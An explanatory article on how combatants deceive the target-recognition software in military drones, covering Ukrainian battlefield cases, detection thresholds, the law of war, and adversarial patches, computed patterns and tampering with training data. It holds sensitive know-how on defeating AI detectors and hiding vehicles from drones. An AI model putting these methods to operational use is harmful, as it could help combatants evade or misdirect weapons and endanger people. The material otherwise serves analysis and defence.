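# Deceiving autonomous weapons: how combatants exploit machine target recognition, and how its limits differ from a soldier's

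## How does a machine recognise a target, and what does it mean to deceive one?

Deceiving an autonomous weapon means making it overlook something it should attack, or attack something it should not. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US military and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) define autonomous weapons in nearly the same words, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Far more weapons use machine target recognition, software that finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data, but still need a person to approve the attack. Anything that misleads the software can mislead both kinds of weapon.

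Military deception long predates target-recognition software. In the American Civil War the Confederate army set out cannons made of tree trunks, and in 1944 a US unit of about 1,100 men used inflatable tanks and recorded sound to impersonate much larger formations. Those tricks worked on human observers. Trained models now do some of the observing, and they often make different mistakes from soldiers. Zebra stripes on a truck are obvious to a person but may hide the truck from a model. A good dummy tank can fool both. A net that blends into a treeline can fool a soldier while an infrared camera detects the warm engine behind it. The evidence for such claims is uneven. Some comes from laboratories and some from the war in Ukraine, but a good deal is argument that nobody has yet tested.

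Call the side that activates the weapon the deployer, and the side that tries to mislead it the deceiver.

### From sensor to attack

Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, break machine recognition in an autonomous weapon into three steps. Sensors collect data, a computer processes the data, and the weapon applies force if the result matches a target profile, the set of conditions that triggers an attack. Their simplest example is a landmine, which is not an autonomous weapon but works on the same principle. Its sensor measures pressure, and its profile might be "more than 10 kg", a condition that a child meets as well as a soldier. More elaborate profiles use the heat shape of a tank or the radio emissions of an air-defence radar, but they too match anything that shares the listed features.

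A deceiver has to falsify whatever the weapon's sensor detects. A visible-light camera records colour, pattern and outline, so paint can change what it records. An infrared camera records heat from engines and bodies, so it works at night and paint has little effect on it. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo, which depends on the target's shape and material. Some weapons can find a target by detecting its emissions, without sending out any signal themselves. The Israeli Mini Harpy, which circles over an area until it finds something to strike, can home in on an enemy radar's emissions and also carries a camera. Cheap drones mostly have only a camera, often a poor one.

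The next component is the detector, a model trained to mark objects in an image. It learns what a truck looks like from examples rather than from a written definition. Geert De Cubber of the Military Academy of Belgium told RFE/RL that developers feed the algorithm a very large number of labelled images, and that it works out for itself how colours, patterns, textures and gradients relate to the labels. Much of the software in Ukrainian drones builds on free code such as YOLOv8 ("You Only Look Once"), according to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. For each video frame, a detector of this type returns a set of boxes, each with a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system treats a box as a target if its score is above a set threshold and discards it otherwise. The remaining boxes go to a person for approval or, in an autonomous weapon, lead straight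 to the attack.

The score measures how closely the pixels in the box resemble what the detector learned to call a truck, with no separate check on whether a truck is there. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the system compares camera images with preloaded examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. So an object unlike the training images (engineers call it out of distribution) may score low whatever it is.

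Labels can also be too coarse for the decisions that depend on them. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, told the Kyiv Independent that the systems could tell a tank from a human, but that telling a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved". She partly blamed the data, since most of the footage gathered by Ukrainian drones comes from cheap analogue cameras. The systems have advanced since her interview, which predates the summer of 2026, but better cameras alone would not solve the problem, because a soldier out of uniform can look identical to a civilian.

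### Who chooses the target

People use "autonomous" for very different arrangements, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For example, Janes, the defence publisher, relayed a Russian security source's statement of September 2026 that most of the "autonomously guided" drones Ukraine sends into Russia follow routes programmed before launch. This describes autonomous navigation but leaves open who or what picks the target.

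When a human looks at a target matters for deception. In some systems the software only proposes targets. MetaConstellation, a program by the US company Palantir, combines satellite, drone and public data and highlights possible targets on a digital map of Ukraine. Officers then choose which to strike and with which weapons. +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that the Israeli systems Lavender and The Gospel generate and rank targets for human approval. The Israeli military disputes this and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

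Terminal guidance, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy, is different and far more common on the front in Ukraine. A pilot picks an object on the screen, and software steers the drone through the last stretch, even after jamming has cut the radio link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*, from June 2025, described drones that store an image of a target and lock onto it as it moves, but could not tell targets apart on their own. The newsletter Trench Art dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance on small quadcopters to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. It caught on because it makes drones more likely to hit their targets. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites a CSIS finding, drawn from dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, that it raises hit rates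 from 10–20% to 70–80%. Interviews with people who fly and sell the equipment are weaker evidence than a controlled trial, but optimism alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

Some products combine the two. The Hornet is a US-made attack drone that Ukraine has flown since the spring of 2026. Its operator can reportedly choose an object, which the software may already have flagged, and the drone then attacks without further help. Some experts suspect it can also find and strike targets without human involvement. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

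Full autonomy has existed for years in a narrow form. Naval guns such as Goalkeeper and Phalanx fire at incoming projectiles in response to sensor input. They have caused little controversy because the operator is close by and few civilian objects resemble a missile heading for a ship. Fully autonomous attacks on ground targets are newer and rarer. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes the Russian V2U drone, reportedly in the field since early 2025. Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer inside, and the variants they recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that an operator would need.

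The best-documented case is a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Hindustan Times, a New York Times investigation found that Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 km behind the front, with no radio link back. Onboard software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. One drone flew wide, struck an apartment building and killed three people. Investigators could read the code because the computer in the wreckage was not encrypted. Salon treats this as a lesser form of autonomous targeting, since humans chose the petrol station and the software chose only the aim point. It still meets the definition above, because no person designated the object the drone aimed at. The account relies on wreckage held by Ukraine and on Ukrainian officials and investigators.

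In the autumn of 2026, terminal guidance and software that proposes targets are routine, while autonomous attacks on ground targets occur but are rare. Salon knows of no reliable count, but estimates that drones with any such autonomous functions make up a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used. A drone that needs approval to attack can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that does not, and Kayser and Pletsch observe that a manufacturer can easily remove the approval step.

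The deceiver's task depends on the arrangement. Against terminal guidance, he has to fool the pilot before the lock or break the lock afterwards, for instance with smoke or shadow. Against a fully autonomous drone, he has to fool only the software. With proposal software, human approval filters out only false detections. The reviewer may notice that a flagged object is a bus, but will not see a truck that the software never flagged unless somebody is also watching the raw video.

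### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a real target that the system does not recognise, and a false alarm is something else that it wrongly recognises as a target. Adjusting the threshold to reduce one increases the other, sometimes sharply.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass under a drone and 20 of them are military. At a low threshold, the detector finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 2% of the other 980 as military. At a high threshold, it finds 70% and wrongly marks 0.5%.

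| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles found, of 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Misses | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms, of 980 other vehicles | about 20 | about 5 |
| Share of marked vehicles that are military | 48% | 74% |

A false-alarm rate of 2% sounds respectable, and yet more than half of the marked vehicles are civilian. The reason is the mix of traffic. If $p$ is the share of military vehicles on the road, $r$ the share of them that the detector finds and $f$ the share of other vehicles that it wrongly marks, then the share of marks that are correct is

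$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.02$, $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.02$ this comes to 0.48. At the same threshold, about 92% of the same detector's marks are wrong over a road where only 2 in 1,000 vehicles are military, compared with about 2% over a column where half are. A test result from one place is therefore a poor guide to the danger to civilians in another.

Now suppose a deceiver parks a plywood launcher that scores 0.6 and throws a net over a real launcher, which lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.6. With the threshold at 0.5, the weapon attacks both. If the deployer raises the threshold to 0.7 to avoid wasting drones on plywood, the weapon attacks neither. No threshold can separate the two launchers, because they have the same score. The deployer needs another way to distinguish them, such as a better detector, a second sensor or a human who takes another look.

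Where should the threshold stand, then? If the score were a true probability $s$ that the object is a target, decision theory would give a clean answer. Let $B$ be the value of hitting a real target and $H$ the harm of hitting a wrong one. Attacking makes sense only if $sB > (1-s)H$, that is, if

$$s > \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

If a detector's scores were accurate probabilities, a deployer who thinks a wrong strike nine times as bad as a lost opportunity should set the threshold at 0.9. But the scores of trained detectors are often poor estimates of probability even in peaceful conditions, and a deceiver makes them worse by choosing what to put in front of the camera. Under the law of war, an attacker must direct an attack at a specific military objective, but the legal scholar Joshua Hughes notes that neither the official commentary on that rule nor the case law specifies how confident the attacker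 must be.

### Deceiving something that has no mind

A common philosophical definition says that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief. By that definition, nobody has ever deceived a drone, because drones have no beliefs. Military manuals also tend to treat deception as influencing an enemy commander's mind, and some list camouflage separately for that reason. Calling the commander who launched the drone indirectly deceived when it hits a plywood launcher instead of a real one also stretches the word, because he may have had no belief about that particular decoy.

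Scholars who do speak of deceived weapons borrow a looser sense of the word from biology, where deception needs neither an intention nor a believer. For example, birds leave the viceroy butterfly alone because it has the markings of the inedible monarch. These scholars use "deceived" as shorthand for any case in which misleading input disrupts what the weapon does, though they admit to some unease about how human the word sounds. They also stipulate that calling a weapon deceived does not shift responsibility to it from the people who develop and use it.

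The shorthand also covers accidents. In 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds triggered a missile warning in a Soviet satellite system, so in this sense the sun deceived the satellites. For war, it helps to focus on the narrower case in which someone arranges the input and benefits from the error. This requires a deceiver with a purpose and a system whose output the deceiver can influence, but it still doesn't require a theory of machine minds.

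A combatant can interfere with machine recognition at several points. The oldest option is to hide the object, either by keeping it out of the sensor's view or by making it score below the detection threshold. Nets, smoke and odd paint can all do this. He can also disguise the object so that the detector gives it a confident but wrong label. If a tank's heat signature resembles a lorry's, for example, the software detects the tank but labels it a lorry. Some disguises use an adversarial pattern, a print computed to make a detector err, which need not mislead a human.

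Imitation, by contrast, aims to cause false alarms. During the Vietnam War, communist soldiers hung bags of urine near the American "people sniffers" along jungle trails and played recordings of vehicles next to the microphones, and bombers attacked places where there was nobody. A decoy, any object or signal made to be taken for a real target, deceives a drone's camera in the same way.

Long before the battle, a deceiver who can slip doctored images into a detector's training data can plant an error to use later. The sensor still works properly, and the detector does what it learned to do.

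The last option exploits the rules that make a weapon hold fire and leaves recognition alone. If a weapon is programmed to spare ambulances, funeral processions and children, a fighter might paint a red cross on his truck, join a procession or, in one deliberately absurd example from the literature, walk on his knees to pass for a child. The funeral and the kneeling fighter are thought experiments, and no one has reported either being tried against a real autonomous weapon. They show a drawback of programming more restraint into a weapon, which is that fighters can imitate any protected category it can recognise.

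This list excludes jamming and false satellite-navigation signals because they attack the radio link or the drone's ability to locate itself. They still matter indirectly, because the better jamming works, the more an attack relies on software of the kind that paint and plywood can mislead. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) explains that Ukraine's long-range drones get round jamming and false signals by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below with stored satellite images, and then analyse live video to identify military equipment for the final approach.

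### What the law calls a trick

Deceiving the enemy is legal within limits, set mainly by Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Three of the Protocol's rules govern any attack, with any weapon. Distinction (Article 48) requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality (Article 51) forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to harm civilians excessively in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions (Article 57) require the attacker to take constant care to spare civilians. This includes doing what is feasible to verify the target, choosing means that limit the harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

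Article 37 distinguishes ruses from perfidy. A ruse is a permitted deception, such as camouflage, a decoy or false information. Camouflage qualifies, according to Hughes, because it misleads the enemy without inviting his confidence. Perfidy is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting him to believe that the law protects the deceiver, and then betraying that belief. Soldiers who open fire from a vehicle marked as an ambulance commit perfidy. Whether the article applies to machines is open to dispute, because it refers to confidence and belief, which a detector does not have.

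No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN framework that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on them. The parties did not agree that it would be binding. The ICRC had wanted an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. It is asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people and on those whose effects are unpredictable.

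## Can paint, covers and odd behaviour hide a target from a trained detector?

A driver may be able to get a truck past a drone just by making it look unlike the trucks in the detector's training images, even if anyone at the roadside could still tell what it was.

Paint, covers and odd behaviour can hide a target from a trained detector because training favours any image feature that helps predict the label. In Ukraine, forest-green paint and the letter Z, a symbol of the Russian invasion, are obvious cues of this kind, according to RFE/RL. A detector that relies on them will do well on every test image that contains them. A soldier who sees a pink truck with no Z unloading shells at a gun position knows what it is for. The detector lacks both of those strong cues, and the unloading does not help it identify the truck unless the training images showed that too.

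The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point says that machine-learning algorithms identify patterns reliably only in conditions consistent with their training. This is too strong as a general rule, because very large training sets have made some models far more tolerant of unfamiliar conditions. It is more accurate for small detectors trained on a few kinds of vehicle.

Some of the narrowness is deliberate. Geert De Cubber, a Belgian specialist in autonomous systems, told RFE/RL that developers who train an algorithm on military buses "wouldn't want it to generalize the detection to school buses". Making the detector more tolerant of strange-looking trucks therefore risks more false alarms on civilian trucks.

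### Familiar objects at odd angles

The classic laboratory demonstration used unusual poses rather than paint. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used 3D computer models of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles, to make images for Inception-v3, a Google image classifier. (A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, whereas a detector also locates the object.) The classifier correctly labelled 83% of the images that showed objects from ordinary angles, slightly more than the 77% it managed on a standard set of photographs, so the failures that followed were not simply due to the images being artificial. When the researchers rotated each object at random and moved it around the frame, closer and further away, the classifier got only 3.09% of the images right for the median object. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly labelled pose could be enough to make it fail.

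The 3% figure exaggerates how easily unusual poses would fool a drone's detector. Many of the random poses show a vehicle upside down, very far away or so close that it overflows the frame, which is seldom how a truck on a road appears. The classifier was also trained on photographs meant for human viewers, mostly taken from familiar angles. A detector trained on drone footage would have many examples of trucks from above, so an unusual pose for it might be a truck on its side in a ditch.

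The classifier's confidence in its wrong labels matters more for a weapon. Its median confidence was 0.41 when it was right and 0.21 when it was wrong, so a confidence threshold would discard many of the wrong labels, and the usual result would be a missed detection. But the 30 objects still received 797 different wrong labels with confidence above 0.7.

The failures also carried over to other models. When Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence and showed them to two other classifiers trained on the same photographs, both failed on more than 99% of them. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different set of images and an older relative of the YOLOv8 code in many Ukrainian drones, failed on 75.5%. A deceiver may therefore not need a copy of the enemy's software, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. A truck can end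 up at a strange angle by accident or because somebody parked it that way, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places the experiment on the boundary between natural failure and deliberate attack.

Adding the odd poses to the training data helped little with objects the classifier hadn't been trained on. When the researchers retrained an older classifier, AlexNet, this way, its error rate on new random poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on seven other objects from the same classes. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise those 30 computer models.

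Later models do better, but by widely varying margins. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on 17 objects, including a tank, a jeep and a cannon. Every network lost between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points of accuracy when the objects were not upright. The best network, trained on 300 million images, still confused a tank turned 90 degrees with a shield, and a cannon with a harp or a guillotine.

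Abbas and Deny also combined two changes, turning the objects and altering their size. A simple rule predicted the result well for most networks:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{turned and resized}) \approx P(\text{correct}\mid\text{turned}) \times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{resized}).$$

If each of two changes alone leaves a network right 80% of the time, both together leave it right about 64% of the time. This rule was not tested on paint, tarpaulins and clutter, but if it extends to them, several weak tricks on one vehicle could add up to a strong one. In the same paper, however, the networks lost only 5.2 points on average when tested on real objects filmed by people walking around them, compared with ordinary photographs, and four of the networks lost almost nothing. Computer-generated poses are harder for the networks than most of what a camera records.

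By 2024 at least one system could recognise objects in unusual poses almost as well as people. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose between two names for each object, so guessing would score 50%. The best of five vision networks scored 70.1% on turned objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google vision-language model (one that takes both images and text), scored 97.7%, close to the 98.9% of people with unlimited time to look. The GPT-4 and Claude models of the time lost much more accuracy than Gemini. The test was deliberately hard for networks, since nearly half of the turned images were ones that another network had got wrong, but the best vision network still scored only 82% on the rest.

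Tests from 2026 mostly measure whether models can judge or predict rotation, not whether they can recognise a rotated object. The 12 vision-language models in *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) noticed on average 87.8% of the time that an object had turned, but judged poorly by how much. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), nine open models did no better than chance, or barely better, at picking out the upside-down version of a picture from four candidates. A model can fail both tests and still recognise an overturned truck. The thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) is more directly relevant. It reports that training on rotated images fully corrected the errors rotation had caused in Google's Gemma-3, but this result covers only one model and one kind of change.

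So some machines can now recognise familiar things in unfamiliar positions. But Gemini 1.5 ran on Google's servers, while a cheap drone carries a small computer running a small detector, which is more like the networks that failed. A drone with a satellite link could in principle send its video to a larger model while the link holds.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

People can also make themselves unlike a detector's training data by moving strangely. The best-known case comes from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, deputy director of the Defense Sciences Office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The case involved a system for detecting approaching people, part of Squad X, a DARPA programme to make infantry squads more aware of their surroundings.

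Eight Marines tried to reach a DARPA robot without being detected, and its system detected none of them. A squad had spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. On the seventh day the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and any Marine who could touch it before it detected him would win. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more approached under a cardboard box, giggling audibly the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and walked up disguised as a tree, with little more than his smile showing, according to a book excerpt cited in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*.

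The retellings agree closely, except that WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) gives the distance as 300 yards. They describe the methods of only five of the eight Marines. Their agreement adds little evidence, since they all rely on Root's recollection as Scharre recorded it. However, DARPA has more or less confirmed that the trial happened. A spokesperson told Business Insider, for *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), that the story appeared to refer to an early prototype test, and that the next experiment "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment". The statement contained no figures. The date of the trial is unclear, but the late 2010s are a reasonable guess, since DARPA (2016) described Squad X as a new effort in March 2016 and Army Times' *DARPA program blending robots in the squad to find and destroy threats* (2018) covered experiments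 in which Marines tested its equipment.

According to Scharre, the system had learned to detect humans walking but had not been trained on humans somersaulting or hiding in boxes. Root added that people are harder to recognise than vehicles. A tank looks like a tank even when it moves, he said, while a walking human looks different from a standing one, and a human with a weapon looks different again.

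The story shows that a detector with narrow training can overlook people whom a sentry would probably notice at once, but not how often this happens. Nobody has published how many normally walking Marines the system detected that day, or how often it raised false alarms, and a detector with its threshold set too high would also have missed everyone. Eight Marines is also a small sample. If the system had a 31% chance of detecting each one, it would still miss all eight about one time in twenty, because $0.69^8 \approx 0.05$. Two pairs went together, so there were at most six separate approaches, and with six the same calculation gives 39%.

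The Marines also had an unusual advantage. They had spent six days producing the training data, so they knew exactly what it contained. An enemy would have to guess, or risk his life experimenting. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, let alone later. His more lasting point was that an army faces people who keep looking for new tricks. Hiding under a cardboard box is a more practical tactic than somersaulting for 300 metres, which a tired soldier carrying a rifle is unlikely to do.

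### Tyres on bombers

The earliest well-known wartime case that people now explain this way dates from 2023. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* recounts that satellite images that year showed Russian strategic bombers parked with car tyres across their wings. The images baffled observers at the time. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, offered an explanation at an event recorded in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). She said that if you look for a plane from above and there are tyres on top of its wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

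RFE/RL and Euromaidan Press both connect Moore's remark with the Russian bombers, but in her answer she called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and did not mention Russia. She complained that users who notice such a change may wait six months for a corrected model, after which the enemy can put something else on the wings. Her remark is good evidence that people who work with these models know the failure well, but much weaker evidence that the tyres ever saved a bomber. She gave no figures for how many models fail or how often.

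Tyres leave the outline of an aircraft almost unchanged. If they defeat a model, the model presumably relies heavily on the smooth, even surface of the wings and less on the shape that a person would look for. The people who puzzled over the satellite images in 2023 easily recognised the bombers underneath. The trick therefore makes most sense against a weapon that chooses its own aim point with nobody watching. RFE/RL suggests it might mislead long-range missiles programmed to find aircraft on an airfield.

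### Striped trucks

In early June 2026, Russian and Ukrainian Telegram channels posted photographs of KamAZ army trucks with black and white stripes. A truck with black and white swirls appeared soon afterwards. Ukraine was then expanding its attacks on Russian supply vehicles far behind the front, and the stripes seemed intended to confuse the American-made Hornet. According to Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), relaying a report in The Telegraph, developers trained the Hornet's software on thousands of hours of video of Russian military equipment. The Hornet searches for targets between 30 and 180 km behind the front.

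De Cubber told RFE/RL that if the patterns were missing from the drone's database, "they would certainly have an effect on the performance of the detector". Todd Humphreys, who works on aerospace and AI at the University of Texas at Austin, agreed and thought the paint might be more effective than many people realise. He said it makes the vehicles look different from the detector's training data, although any one design would work only until the developers retrained the detector on it.

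Ukrainian analysts were scornful of the stripes, which resemble the dazzle camouflage that made it hard for submarine crews in the First World War to judge a ship's speed and direction. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's report *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, the analysts objected that dazzle worked against optical rangefinders, on large ships at long distances, and that machine vision works on entirely different principles. That is correct but misses Humphreys's argument, which is that the stripes need only be absent from a detector's training images to confuse it, whether or not they distort estimates of speed.

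Defence Express, a Ukrainian publication on military technology, made the more convincing objection that if a striped KamAZ comes into an operator's sights, the paint will have little effect beyond perhaps a psychological one, and an operator with a thermal camera may not even notice it. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* reports the argument in Bulgarian. Brave1's assurance that a human authorises every strike supports this objection, though its spokesman also told RFE/RL that AI "may help at certain parts of the process".

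Human approval does not settle the question, because it does nothing about misses. Suppose that the software flags a truck with probability $r$, that the operator spots an unflagged truck unaided with probability $h$, and that he attacks every truck he knows about. The chance of an attack is then

$$r + (1-r)h.$$

In an example with invented numbers, stripes reduce $r$ from 0.9 to 0.4. If one operator watches one video feed closely, $h$ might be 0.9, and the stripes reduce the chance of an attack only from 99% to 94%. If he supervises several drones at once, which RFE/RL says the Hornet may allow, $h$ might be 0.3, and the chance falls from 93% to 58%. Humphreys could therefore be right when the operator is busy, though Defence Express is right when he is attentive.

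The stripes also make a truck easier to identify as military. On a road that soldiers share with civilians, a plain KamAZ might pass for a commercial truck, but operators who have heard about the paint can be almost certain that a zebra-striped one belongs to the Russian army.

Nobody appears to have published a measured effect for either the stripes or the tyres. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from Humphreys's own laboratory, the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, repeats his reasoning without test results. Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but would not comment on specifics. Anyone with the Hornet's software and enough footage could easily test the stripes by comparing the software's scores for striped and plain trucks at the same distance and in the same light, but the people best placed to do so have good reason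 to keep the results secret.

Outsiders have to rely on counts of destroyed vehicles. Tochnyi, a group that studies public footage, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, before the first striped trucks were widely noticed. A later count could show how many striped trucks Ukraine hit, but nobody could tell whether the paint worked without also knowing how many striped trucks had driven the same roads.

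Other changes, made to protect vehicles from drones, may confuse detectors by accident. For example, both armies weld corrugated metal sheds over tanks or add metal rods that branch out like a dandelion, to keep the explosion away from the hull. A tank inside a shed no longer looks like most photographs of tanks.

### Covers and smoke

Moore also mentioned the use of tarpaulins as an enemy habit that a model may not be ready for. A tarpaulin hides a target's colours and much of its outline from soldiers and detectors alike, although a person may still guess what is underneath from the size of the bulge and the wheel tracks leading up to it. Thermal covers and smoke go further by keeping the signal from reaching the sensor, so it matters much less whether a soldier or a detector examines the image.

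A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, which every object gives off according to its temperature and surface. The total power radiated per unit of area is

$$M = \varepsilon\sigma T^4,$$

where $T$ is the absolute temperature, $\sigma$ is a constant, and the emissivity $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, describes how readily the surface radiates. An engine deck at 77 °C (350 K) radiates about 2.1 times as much as soil at 17 °C (290 K) with the same emissivity, since $(350/290)^4 \approx 2.1$. On the screen it stands out as a bright patch.

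A thermal cover can use insulation and an air gap to keep its outer surface near the temperature of the ground, or a metallic coating to lower its emissivity. A running engine needs air and keeps producing heat that must escape somewhere, so covers suit parked vehicles better than moving ones. A surface that radiates poorly also reflects well, so a metallic cover can look darker than the field around it when it reflects a clear night sky, which is very cold in the infrared. The direction of these effects follows from the physics, but field trials are needed to establish how well a particular cover hides a particular vehicle.

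Smoke absorbs and scatters light on its way to the camera. The fraction that gets through a cloud is $e^{-\alpha cL}$, where $c$ is the concentration of the smoke, $L$ is the thickness of the cloud along the line of sight, and $\alpha$ is a number that depends on the smoke and the wavelength. If a cloud lets through 10% of the light, one twice as thick lets through 1%. Ordinary smoke often blocks visible light well but thermal infrared badly, because its particles are small compared with infrared wavelengths. Armies therefore also use smokes that block infrared, though radar passes through most of them.

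Retraining a detector cannot recover a signal that never reached the camera. If smoke blocks the view, the deployer has to use another sensor, find another viewing angle or wait for the wind to clear the smoke, whether a detector or a person is examining the image.

Soldiers and machines still differ somewhat, because a person can treat a failed attempt at hiding as a clue. A person who sees a cold, sharp-edged rectangle in a warm field will wonder what is under it, and one who sees smoke rise beside a road can infer that somebody there has something to hide. A detector trained on hot vehicles may detect nothing in either case. A drone operator who sees the smoke can keep circling, or guess where the target is and strike into the cloud. If the drone has already locked onto a truck and lost its radio link, the operator can no longer intervene, and smoke that breaks the lock may save the truck.

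## How do computed patterns and tampered training data work, and do they work outdoors?

An adversarial pattern works by pulling the detector's score for a target in plain view below the detection threshold. Unlike smoke and thermal covers, which keep information from the camera, the pattern must be recorded clearly to work. This method succeeds very often on a computer, but results outdoors are uneven. Printed clothes have hidden people from detectors at close range, but patches on a vehicle failed in a drone trial, and nobody appears to have shown a computed pattern working in a war. A deceiver may also tamper with the detector's training data, which is harder to arrange and much harder to notice.

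### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest possible detector multiplies the brightness $x_i$ of each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$S = b + \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels and the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. The deceiver changes every pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of the range from black to white, which a person would hardly notice. He darkens the pixels with positive weights and lightens those with negative ones, so every change lowers the score. Each change lowers it by an average of $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1.

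If the detector turns $S$ into a confidence with the usual S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-S})$, a fall in $S$ from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the confidence from 0.62 to 0.38. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so the detector no longer reports the target.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, random changes typically shift the score by about $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0001 = 0.01$, a hundredth of the shift from directed changes. A detector can therefore work well with a grainy camera and still fail on a change fainter than the grain. Real detectors are not linear, but they respond roughly linearly to small changes. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate which direction of change is harmful for each pixel.

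A combatant can't adjust every pixel in the enemy's camera, but he can make large changes to a small part of the scene. In the example, turning 200 mid-grey pixels black or white, whichever lowers the score, also lowers it by 1, since $200 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 1$. An adversarial patch works this way, covering a small area with strong colours. Anyone can see the patch, but it gives a person no reason to think the truck underneath isn't a truck.

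### One pattern for many views

A printed pattern has to work from angles and distances that the deceiver does not choose, in whatever light there is. He therefore looks for the pattern with the lowest average score over many simulated views:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[S(t(x,\delta))\big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $x$ is the scene, $t$ is a random combination of angle, distance and lighting, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such combinations. Anish Athalye and colleagues formalised this averaging. In 2018 they 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern that made a vision algorithm classify it as a rifle, which showed that a computed pattern could still work on a solid object. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the US research institute RAND, cites the turtle as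 a famous example.

Aircraft and ships are too large for ordinary camouflage nets, so in 2020 researchers proposed laying patches on top of them instead. In their tests, a patch that covered a small part of an aircraft could hide the whole aircraft from a detector. They called this a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage, but had tried it only on digital images.

A pattern averaged over many views works less reliably than one computed for a single view. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured the difference in a simulated city. The researchers put a decal two metres wide on the roof or flat cargo bed of a vehicle to attack a segmentation model, which labels every pixel in an image instead of drawing boxes. When they computed a separate pattern for each of 24 views, the model missed the vehicle every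 time. A single pattern for all vehicles and views succeeded in 58% of those views, and in 42% when they restricted it to shapes and colours that a printer could reproduce.

The single-view patterns also hid 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, compared with 6.5% for the general pattern. So a pattern that has to work everywhere mostly hides what it covers, as a plain sheet would, and loses much of the effect on uncovered areas that makes adversarial patterns impressive in demonstrations.

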